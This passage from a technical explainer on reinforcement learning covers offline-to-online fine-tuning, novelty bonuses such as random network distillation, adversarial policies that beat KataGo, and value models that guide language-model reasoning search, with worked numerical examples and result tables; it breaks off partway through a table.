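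The critics still fit the new data well, but their errors on the old data grew. Zhou and colleagues describe a downward spiral in which the first online transitions lead to unfamiliar state-action pairs, whose values pessimistic training has pushed very low. Those low values enter the targets and lower the estimates for the new experience. By the time the values recover, the policy has lost what it learned offline.

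Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) first runs the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without changing it, which gives the critic data on the states and actions that the policy produces. It then discards the pretraining data and trains with SAC, using ten critics and layer normalisation but no pessimism or policy constraint. Performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly, and WSRL usually learned as fast as or faster than methods that kept the pretraining data.

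Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that inserts a block into matching holes. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of online training, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A method that started from scratch with the old data in its buffer succeeded in none after 50 minutes, and the arm often drifted into unfamiliar positions and stopped. This is a single task, but it shows that brief practice can be enough when the starting policy is fairly good.

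The old data can be more useful than the pretrained policy when that policy is poor. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, proposed relying on the pretrained policy if it scores higher than the average episode in the dataset, and on the dataset if the policy scores lower. They tested this rule on 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method.

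| Pretrained policy compared with the data | Relying on the policy worked better | About equal | Relying on the data worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 cases and predicted the wrong direction in 3. When the policy and the data were about equally good, it was right in only 2 of 8 cases.

Pretraining can produce a good policy without a useful critic. In tests on a two-legged runner, *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) compared critics trained online with one that Cal-QL had trained offline. The policy improved faster and reached higher final scores with the online critics. One of these critics didn't match the policy, so scores dropped at first, but they still overtook those achieved with the offline critic.

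Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found another cause of failure, in the part of the agent that proposes actions. If the model that imitates the recorded behaviour keeps training after the old data are gone, it learns to copy the agent's own recent actions, which cover a much narrower range. The agent then stops trying actions whose values the critic could have corrected. Islam and colleagues instead freeze the imitation model when online training begins and continue to train the critic. These are the success rates after a million online steps on two simulated tasks, a robot arm moving cubes and a four-legged robot playing soccer:

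| When imitation stops | Moving cubes | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Making the imitation term ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse. A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented it, but freezing the model gave better results. Each result comes from only three training runs per task, although the same pattern appeared with three algorithms. Freezing failed when the imitation model could represent only one cluster of actions in each state, so the approach needs a model that preserves the variety in the original data. In the simplest of the three algorithms, the agent can choose only among actions that the frozen model generates, so it never tests a useful action that the model leaves out.

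## Novelty bonuses: making unvisited states look valuable on purpose

An agent that can act will test any action it overrates, so a designer can make it explore by deliberately making it overrate unfamiliar actions. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. It also helps with underestimates, because the agent tries an action again even if the first few attempts went badly.

The simplest method adds a bonus of β/√n to the estimated value of an action the agent has tried n times. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one attempt and 0.1 after a hundred. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so the algorithm gives an untried action the highest value it assumes possible.

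The estimate plus the bonus is an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest value that is plausible given the data. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 100 attempts, and another returned 0.2 on its only attempt. Their bounds are 0.7 and 1.2, so the agent tries the second action again. If it keeps returning 0.2, its bound falls to about 0.65 after five attempts, and the agent goes back to the first. Jin and colleagues' penalty for offline learning, 3/√n in the earlier example, is the same kind of term, but it is subtracted from the estimate.

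R-max, an algorithm from 2002, learns a model of the environment and treats any action it has tried too few times in a state as leading to the largest possible reward. It then plans with that model, so it will cross familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one.

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, replaces the bonus with a random draw. The agent draws one value for each action from the range its data allow and takes the action with the highest draw. If the agent knows one action is worth 0.6 and estimates the other at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it tries the second about 21% of the time. Once the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the agent almost never tries the second action.

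### High starting values in a neural network

With a table, the programmer can create optimism by starting every value high. If the side door in the first example starts at 20, its value stays at 20 until the agent opens the door and learns what it is worth.

A neural network doesn't preserve its starting values this way. A programmer can make all its outputs start at 20 by raising one constant in the last layer, but every output shares that constant, so training on visited states can lower the door's value before the agent opens it. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with ten small networks whose last-layer constant started at 3. After training on a few points, the networks gave very different outputs elsewhere, which didn't reliably stay high. Accidental overestimates can't replace high starting values, because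 they may not occur at the actions the agent should explore.

Adding a count bonus to the reward doesn't solve this either, because the agent receives the bonus only for actions it has already taken. Rashid and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, worth 0.1 and 1, whose value estimates both start at 0. If the agent takes the worse action first, that action's estimate rises above 0, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries the other. A bonus for the first attempt raises that estimate even further.

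Their algorithm, OPIQ, adds the optimism outside the network:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M,

where N counts the attempts, C sets the size of the optimism and M sets how fast it fades. With C = 2 and M = 2, the worse action has a Q⁺ of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 after one attempt, while the untried action has a Q⁺ of 2. The agent therefore tries the better action next. OPIQ uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to compute training targets, and it also keeps a count bonus in the reward.

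Exact counts are of little use when almost every screen is new, so OPIQ counts similar inputs together. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it counts shrunken versions of the screen. Of the methods that Rashid and colleagues compared in a maze with a single distant reward, only OPIQ found the goal. The others included deep Q-networks with count bonuses in the reward. Raising the last-layer constant had very little effect in the maze, although it had helped considerably on a simpler task, a chain of 100 states.

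Using Q⁺ only to choose actions was enough to find the goal in the maze, but on the chain it gave worse and less consistent results than using Q⁺ for both action selection and the targets. Rashid and colleagues also tested an ensemble with random prior functions, a deep learning method related to Thompson sampling. It did poorly in the maze and much better on Montezuma's Revenge, though still well below OPIQ.

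### Random network distillation

Counting requires a decision about which inputs are similar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty with the error of a neural network instead. Random network distillation (RND) works as follows:

1. A target network with random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). Its weights never change.
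2. A predictor network, g, trains on the observations the agent collects and learns to output the same numbers.
3. The bonus for an observation is the predictor's squared error, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The algorithm divides the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of past bonus returns, to keep it on a consistent scale, and adds it to the reward.

Suppose the target outputs (0.4, −0.7) for a screen and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.3). The bonus before scaling is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. As the agent sees that screen and similar ones more often, the predictor learns to match the target's outputs and the bonus approaches zero.

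The predictor could in principle learn to match the target even on screens it has never seen, which would remove their bonus. To test for this, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, and varied the number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so the error behaved roughly like a count-based bonus.

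RND is closely related to the random prior functions used in ensembles. Burda and colleagues point out that RND's prediction error can be interpreted as an ensemble's uncertainty about predicting zero, with each output treated as one member of the ensemble.

The agent's critic has two outputs, called value heads. V_E estimates future task reward, and V_I estimates future bonuses. The algorithm trains the policy using their sum. Separate heads let it treat the end of a game differently for task reward and bonuses. Future task reward stops counting at "game over", since otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, lose on purpose and repeat. Future bonuses continue to count, because a room first reached in the next game is still new. When Burda and colleagues stopped counting both at "game over", agents with two heads did not perform better than agents with one.

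### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps, and even with perfect play goes hundreds of steps between rewards. RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

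Later methods have far exceeded that score. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) collects the following results for three games and adds those of its own method, GowU. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are later agents that also train on novelty bonuses, while Go-Explore saves promising game states and returns to them.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
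|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (read from a graph) | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU, final policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

GowU still uses RND's error, but not as a reward. It runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, GowU restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score, using RND's error to break ties. Exploration failed without this novelty measure. The exploration phase trains no critic or policy. A second phase then trains a policy on the best sequences found.

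The comparison favours methods that can restore a saved game, which a physical robot can't do. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that works without that ability and learns skills lasting many steps from a single running game. On Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer outscored the three other agents tested but did not beat the human reference score. It trained on 200 million frames, about a tenth of what most of the RND experiments used.

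### How the value of novelty spreads

Because the bonus is part of the reward, bootstrapping passes its value back to earlier states. Suppose moving forward from C in the chain from A to B to C now leads to a new room and earns a bonus of 1, with no other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, V_I is 1 at C, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A. The agent may have visited A and B thousands of times, so they earn no bonus. They are valuable only because they lead towards the new room, and that value leads the agent through them to reach it.

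Discounting weakens the effect of distant bonuses. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Burda and colleagues used for bonuses in their main comparisons, a bonus 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must get through two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, so the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors closed, even though opening them earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave too little incentive to save the keys, and RND agents only occasionally finished the level.

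### What remains when the bonus fades

A bonus raises values only temporarily, but a cached value doesn't fall as soon as the bonus does. With the count formula, the bonus for entering the new room is 0.1 on the hundredth visit, so the correct value at A drops from 0.81 to 0.081. The estimate at A falls only after training has updated C, then B, then A. Old bonuses stored in a replay buffer would delay the fall further, so Rashid and colleagues recompute the counts each time they reuse a transition.

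New experience corrects the outdated value as the agent keeps acting, but the policy may change more slowly. Once the bonus is gone, a habit created by the bonus should disappear if it reduces task reward. If two actions earn the same task reward, however, training does little to remove the old preference for one of them.

Burda and colleagues found that after the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. For example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. If so, those states were still earning a novelty bonus, and the agent was following a current incentive. The behaviour looks like leftover novelty seeking, but it can't show whether novelty seeking outlasts the bonus,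 because the bonus was still part of the reward.

Other evidence suggests that the behaviour fades along with the bonus. Agents trained only on the bonus touched rewarding objects while doing so was new to them, then had no incentive to continue, so their game scores were not consistently high. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearing bonus among RND's serious drawbacks. The predictor eventually generalises well enough to remove the bonus, and exploration can then stop too early.

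Some designs train the final policy without novelty bonuses. GowU's second phase uses only the game's own rewards. Wayfarer trains its exploratory skills on a separate internal reward, while the network that selects when to use them learns from task reward. In one run on Montezuma's Revenge, this network selected the skills often just after the agent reached a new room and used single actions more as the room became familiar.

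### The noisy television

A bonus may never fade if it rewards an agent for failing to predict what it will see next. The agent can keep earning this bonus by watching television static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent trains. Tossing a coin has the same effect, since the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, tossing the coin forever is worth 25, which outweighs any smaller one-time bonus for a discovery.

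Burda and colleagues saw this happen when they replaced RND's bonus with the error in predicting features of the next screen. In their version of Montezuma's Revenge, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. The agent averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict which room it would be in after the next step.

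RND avoids this problem in part because its target depends only on the current screen and contains no randomness, so the predictor can learn a screen that repeats. But each frame of static is a different screen, and Mhammedi and Cohan note that RND can keep rating random observations as novel.

One alternative rewards the agent when its predictor improves, and this improvement stops once only noise is left to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent with such a bonus reached a non-trivial score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Rewarding varied experience directly can fail even without prediction errors. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a reward for visiting a wide spread of states. In its three-state example, every optimal policy goes to a random state that gives no information and stays there.

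### The same detector as a penalty

A novelty detector can also keep an offline agent away from unfamiliar actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) proposed subtracting the novelty bonus instead of adding it. The effect depends on where they subtract it. In the earlier example, the move from s₀ to s₁ is recorded, but an untried action in s₁ has a false estimate of 5. Suppose the detector scores recorded state-action pairs 0 and the untried action 6.

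- Subtracting the score from the reward leaves the target at 0 − 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the recorded move isn't novel.
- Subtracting it from the next value gives 0.9 × max(1 − 0, 5 − 6) = 0.9, which is correct.

The two versions lead to the same policies only when an algorithm can compute the value of every state-action pair exactly, which is impossible when the dataset has gaps.

Rezaeifar and colleagues found that RND couldn't separate recorded actions from others well enough in continuous control, so they used a different detector. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) disputed this finding in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, where RND distinguished recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 critics in tests on a walking robot. The earlier code gave the predictor two fewer layers than the target, which may have prevented it from fitting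 even the recorded data, though Nikulin and colleagues couldn't confirm that the published results used this setting.

RND still performed poorly as a penalty, and Nikulin and colleagues traced the problem to the actor. They removed the critic and trained the actor mainly to lower the penalty, which should have made it imitate the data. With the usual target network, which receives the state and action as one joined list, the actor didn't imitate the data and sometimes moved further from the recorded actions. The penalty was high in the right places, but in a small example its slope pointed towards the recorded actions only when the actor was already close to them.

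Their solution changes the target network so that the state rescales and shifts the features computed from the action. In the small example, the slopes then pointed towards the recorded action from everywhere. The resulting algorithm, SAC-RND, trains the detector on the dataset first and then freezes it, so the penalty doesn't fade as an exploration bonus does. With only two critics, it averaged 85.2 over 18 locomotion datasets, which is well above CQL's average and matches that of EDAC, which uses much larger ensembles. On the AntMaze tasks it averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 for IQL and 83.6 for the ensemble method MSG. Its results there were less consistent, and on one medium maze it averaged 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 across four training runs.

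## Frozen agents in unfamiliar states

Once training stops, an agent no longer corrects its value estimate when an action returns less than predicted. In the earlier example, a learning agent took the overrated action in s₁ three times, then switched to the recorded action, which is worth 1 more. A frozen agent takes the overrated action on every visit, so over 1,000 visits it loses 1,000 instead of 3.

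A frozen agent can also enter states whose values were never used in training, such as Room D, behind the side door in the first example. The effect of a false value in such a state depends on which parts of the trained system are still running.

| What runs after training | How a false value in room D can matter |
|---|---|
| The policy alone | Nothing reads the value. The policy's actions in D extrapolate from what the critic taught it elsewhere. |
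| A policy and a critic | The critic ranks or adjusts actions once the agent is in D. |
| A search with a value network | The search reads D's value before the agent opens the door. |

A search can therefore send an agent into D because D's own value is falsely high, even if training never produced too high a value for the side door.

### When only the policy remains

TD3+BC and IQL both produce a policy that can run without its critic, but the policy still reflects the critic's influence during training. In the motor example, the critic's upward slope of 4 led a TD3+BC actor to choose a torque of 0.35 when the recorded torque was 0.3. The actor's weights store that choice, so the frozen actor repeats it.

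How a policy learns affects how much of the critic's error it picks up. Weighted imitation copies only recorded actions, while a loss like TD3+BC's can push the policy towards untried actions that the critic overrates. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. The TD3+BC-style loss matched or beat weighted imitation in 15. On walker data from exploratory policies, with values from IQL, it scored 191 against 99. In these tests, the benefit of using the critic more fully outweighed the harm from its errors, although the researchers tuned the strength of imitation for each setting by checking performance.

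Park and colleagues then measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training states, other states from the same dataset, and the states the policy itself reached. They trained IQL policies offline on six maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks, then continued training online. In many of these tasks, the policy's actions moved closer to the expert's only in the states it reached itself. The error in those states was also the best predictor of performance.

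Park and colleagues suggest that current offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible for familiar states. The experiment doesn't establish this, because online data come from the states the policy reaches, where one would expect most of the improvement. It does show that tests on states from the dataset can miss large changes in a policy's performance.

Recording a wider range of states can improve a policy even when the recorded actions are worse. When Park and colleagues added noise to the actions of the expert that collected the data, policies trained on the data generally improved in a maze and a pen-turning task.

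### Learning to return to familiar states

Another approach is to teach the policy, before freezing it, to return to states in the dataset. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CQL and TD3+BC on a two-legged runner, then plotted 50,000 states from the dataset and 50,000 that each policy reached. Both policies often entered states outside the dataset, and those states had very low values according to a separate agent trained online.

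Their own method, SCAS, adds random noise to a recorded state s to produce a nearby state ŝ. A learned model of the environment predicts where the policy's action in ŝ would lead. Training then reduces the squared distance between that prediction and the recorded next state s′, giving each recorded move the weight

exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))).

With α = 1, a move that raises the value by 2 counts about 55 times as much as one that lowers it by 2, so the policy learns to return to the better parts of the data. Two earlier methods, SDC and OSR, also steer the agent back towards the data but don't distinguish good states from bad ones. They relied on CQL's penalty to prevent runaway values, a penalty that SCAS didn't need in Mao and colleagues' tests.

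| Method | Average over 12 locomotion datasets | Average over 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OSR | 50.6 | 30.9 |
| SDC | 59.6 | 48.2 |
| IQL | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| SCAS | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Mao and colleagues also added noise to the agents' actions for up to 40 steps per episode at test time. On the hopper and walker datasets they tested, SCAS scored higher than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC, and its performance fell less.

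This is good evidence that a policy can learn to recover from small disturbances, but weaker evidence that most poor performance comes from leaving the recorded states. On the runner dataset that Mao and colleagues used to show the drift, SCAS scored only one point higher than TD3+BC (91.7 against 90.7). SCAS also trains the policy only on states close to recorded ones, so the policy gets no practice in a place as different as room D. Even in those nearby states, its model of the environment has to extrapolate.

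### When the critic still guides actions

A system can keep its critic and use it to improve each action at run time. BCQ does this by generating ten actions and taking the one with the highest estimate. Park and colleagues tested a method that moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the estimate fastest:

new action = a + β × (slope of Q at a).

In the motor example, the policy chooses a torque of 0.3, and the critic's estimate keeps rising from there with a false slope of 4. A small step, with β = 0.05, moves the torque to 0.5, which happens to be the best choice. A larger step, with β = 0.175, moves it to 1, where the estimate is 4.9 but the true value is 0.

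Park and colleagues also tried updating the policy's weights on the states it encountered, with the critic still frozen. Both methods improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks. Neither uses the rewards the agent receives at run time, so if the critic overrates an action, further training moves the policy towards that action and poor results don't correct it.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies guidance applied while the policy is still producing an action. The policy imitates the data and turns random noise into a sequence of five robot actions over ten small steps. At each step, the guidance uses the critic's slope to shift the unfinished actions towards higher value estimates. The critic has trained only on finished actions, so its slope may be meaningless for unfinished ones, which are still partly noise.

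The researchers compared several ways of calculating the slope, using the same critic for all of them. Their own method, QGF, predicts the finished action in one large step and uses the slope there. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for four groups of tasks. The "Cubes" tasks involve moving three or four cubes.

| Where the method takes the slope | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Mixed objects |
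|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the unfinished action (QFQL) | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 |
| At the finished action, traced back through every step | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 |
| At a one-step prediction of the finished action (QGF) | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 |
| At the finished action, which it then adjusts directly | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 |

Guidance using slopes at unfinished actions produced the highest critic estimates, higher even than generating many actions and keeping the best. It also produced the actions farthest from the recorded ones. Yet its success rates were lower than QGF's in three groups and about equal in the fourth. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this guidance exploits the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions.

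The pattern fits that explanation, but a high estimate was not always a bad sign. Among the other methods, those with higher estimates tended to perform better. In two of the four groups, QFQL also beat the method that traces the slope back through every step. A developer who saw only the estimates couldn't tell real improvement from exploitation.

The critic's quality mattered more than the quality of the policy it guided. QGF's performance fell on some tasks when Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on a quarter of the data, but stayed about the same when they reduced only the imitation policy's data to a quarter. Stronger guidance helped considerably in most environments, but too much pushed actions away from the data and lowered performance. The researchers chose the guidance strength by testing in the environment, and a strength that works in familiar states may be too high in unfamiliar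 ones.

Adjusting finished actions did badly here, although Park and colleagues' similar method had often helped. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks and policies were different, but they show that keeping the critic doesn't reliably fix a policy that generalises poorly.

### When values guide a search

A search can check a state's value estimate by evaluating the states that could follow it. KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, uses one neural network both to suggest moves and to estimate its chance of winning. Its search extends promising sequences of moves one position at a time and combines the estimates for the positions it reaches. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

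Search corrects a false estimate only if it extends far enough ahead. Suppose a group of stones is certain to be lost in ten moves, but every sequence in the search stops after six. If the network gives the last position in each sequence a 99% chance of winning, the average over a thousand sequences is still 99%.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a type of position where this failure occurs. The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the stones.

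The opponent is not a strong player in general, since amateurs can beat it. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness:

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Because only 50 games were played at that level, the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be from 58% to 84%, but even 58% is a serious failure for such a strong program.

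The weakness appears across a whole type of position. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and, without help from a program, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have used it against several other Go programs.

KataGo's network learns to predict the actual winners of games that KataGo plays against itself, so bootstrapping doesn't explain its false values. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and habits may seldom test how the program judges rings. They also tested whether the cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns. They replaced it with a vision transformer, and the new program played at a professional level but had the same weakness, which ruled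 out that explanation.

These win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary use, because the opponent steers games towards positions that KataGo misjudges. A non-adversarial environment would produce such positions less often, though it could still do so by chance. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

AlphaGo, an earlier program from Google DeepMind, misjudged a position even though its opponent had not been trained to make it do so. In March 2016, it lost the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Demis Hassabis, who led the team behind the program, said that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that this estimate fell sharply only at move 87 (NPR, *After three losses master go player scores a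 win against computer*, 2016).

The mistake followed Lee's move 78. Michael Redmond, a professional player, later concluded that the move didn't work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). If he was right, 70% may have been a reasonable estimate before AlphaGo replied, and the error was in the reply and in the estimates over the next eight moves. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

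### What retraining fixed

Developers can correct a deployed system by training a new version on its failures. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version using just 32 visits per move.

That success didn't extend to new forms of the same weakness. Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, still capturing rings but in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and also ran nine rounds of their own, alternately training KataGo and the opponent, each against the latest version of the other.

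| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Win rate of an opponent that captures rings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |

The rates show that every version of KataGo tested had a serious weakness. Because the opponents and amounts of search differ between rows, we can't tell from the rates whether KataGo became more or less vulnerable over time. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier opponents in the series. The separately trained opponent won 81% of games with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. To a human player, the new rings differ only subtly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against.

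Retraining on examples of failures can therefore correct those failures without correcting the general misjudgement behind them. It can also leave unrelated weaknesses in place. Another opponent beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits, using a strategy that made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo's developers added examples of that strategy to the training data in February 2024.

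Retraining did make attacks require more resources, and Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining might make them impractical. The Go test is also unusually demanding, because each new opponent searches for any remaining weakness. A delivery robot that keeps getting stuck at the same kind of doorway will record many similar failures, and a new version trained on those records may well stop getting stuck there.

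### Correcting an error during an episode

Even successful retraining comes too late to help in the episode that revealed the problem. If developers release a new version every month, the current one can repeat the error until the next release. Retraining corrects errors as online learning does, but with a much longer delay. That delay may be acceptable when a mistake loses a game, but not when the first mistake injures a patient.

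Some systems can change their behaviour during an episode without changing their weights. Search does this by examining the consequences of possible actions, but KataGo's estimates often fell only when the loss was unavoidable. A network that receives a history of earlier actions and rewards could also adapt, through in-context learning. If an agent opened the side door, found nothing and returned to B, its history would include that result, and the agent could use it to avoid opening the door again.

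This can work only if the network has learned to lower its estimates after such results and can do so in unfamiliar states. The Go and robot experiments didn't test agents trained to adapt this way, so they neither support nor rule out the possibility. But history can help only after the agent has seen a result, and the overrated action in s₁ ends the episode immediately. Unless the agent carries its history into the next episode, it will take the same action again.

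## Value models that guide language-model reasoning

A frozen value model can also guide a language model's reasoning. The value model rates the language model's partial solutions to a problem, and a search program continues the ones with the highest ratings, much as KataGo's search uses its network's estimates of Go positions.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe language-model reasoning in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word), although search methods usually treat a whole reasoning step as one action. In the simplest version, a correct final answer receives a reward of 1 and everything else receives 0. Without discounting, the value of a partial solution is then the probability that the language model will reach the correct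 answer from there.

An action here only adds text to the state, so it has one possible result. Rating an action is therefore the same as rating the text it produces, and the relevant extrapolation is to unvisited states. Nearly all states are unvisited, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, and changing one word of a solution produces a new state. Pan and colleagues point out that a scorer trained on a finite dataset must generalise to states outside it.

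### What the scores mean

Developers rate a language model's work in several ways:

| Scorer | What it rates | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | A partial solution | The language model will probably reach a correct answer from here |
| Process reward model | Each step | The step is correct |
| Final-answer checker | A finished answer | The answer matches a known one, or the code passes its tests |

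In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained value models on solutions written by the language model, 50 for each easier problem and 100 for each harder one. They labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and trained the value model to predict that label from the partial solution. Because the labels aren't computed from other value estimates, false values can't spread through bootstrapping, but the value model can still be wrong about text unlike its training data.

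A process reward model rates whether a step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching a right answer. "Let x be the original price" is a correct step, but it hardly changes that chance. However, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also count models trained to predict the chance of success as process reward models.

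Final-answer checkers are usually the most reliable, but they need a problem with a known answer or code with tests. They can't rate unfinished work, so a search that discards partial solutions has to rely on a learned scorer.

### How one misranking ends a search

Step-level beam search develops several partial solutions at once:

1. The language model writes K possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates each one.
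3. The search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The language model writes K/b continuations of each survivor, and the search returns to the second stage until all b solutions are finished.

Suppose the problem is: "A jacket costs £80. The shop raises the price by 25%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does it cost now?" The answer is £80. The search generates four first steps and keeps two. For simplicity, assume the language model never corrects an earlier mistake.

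| First step | True chance of success | Value model's score |
|---|---|---|
| "After the rise, it costs £100." | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "Together, the changes add 5%." | 0 | 0.70 |
| "The cut is 20% of £80, or £16." | 0 | 0.60 |
| "Multiply £80 by 1.25, then by 0.8." | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The search keeps the two wrong steps. Every later candidate continues one of them, so further searching cannot find the answer. With the right ranking, the search would have kept the two good steps and succeeded more than 99% of the time, even with no more help from the scores. If the four first steps are equally likely, writing two complete solutions independently, without any scorer, would have produced at least one correct answer about 71% of the time.

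Only the order of the scores matters here. If the value model had rated the wrong steps almost correctly, at 0.02 and 0.01, but rated both good steps at 0, the search would have failed in the same way. An underestimate can therefore do as much harm as an overestimate. By contrast, an agent that acts in the world can still take the best familiar action when it underrates an unfamiliar one.

### More samples, then a growing loss

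Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently. They tested the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems at five levels of difficulty. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

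Value-guided search did better than repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but repeated sampling overtook it as the number of solutions grew. On MATH, repeated sampling caught up at 4 solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. The search fell behind even though it generated more text per finished solution, since it produced eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

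The table shows coverage with search minus coverage with repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. "Held out" means the researchers left that level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
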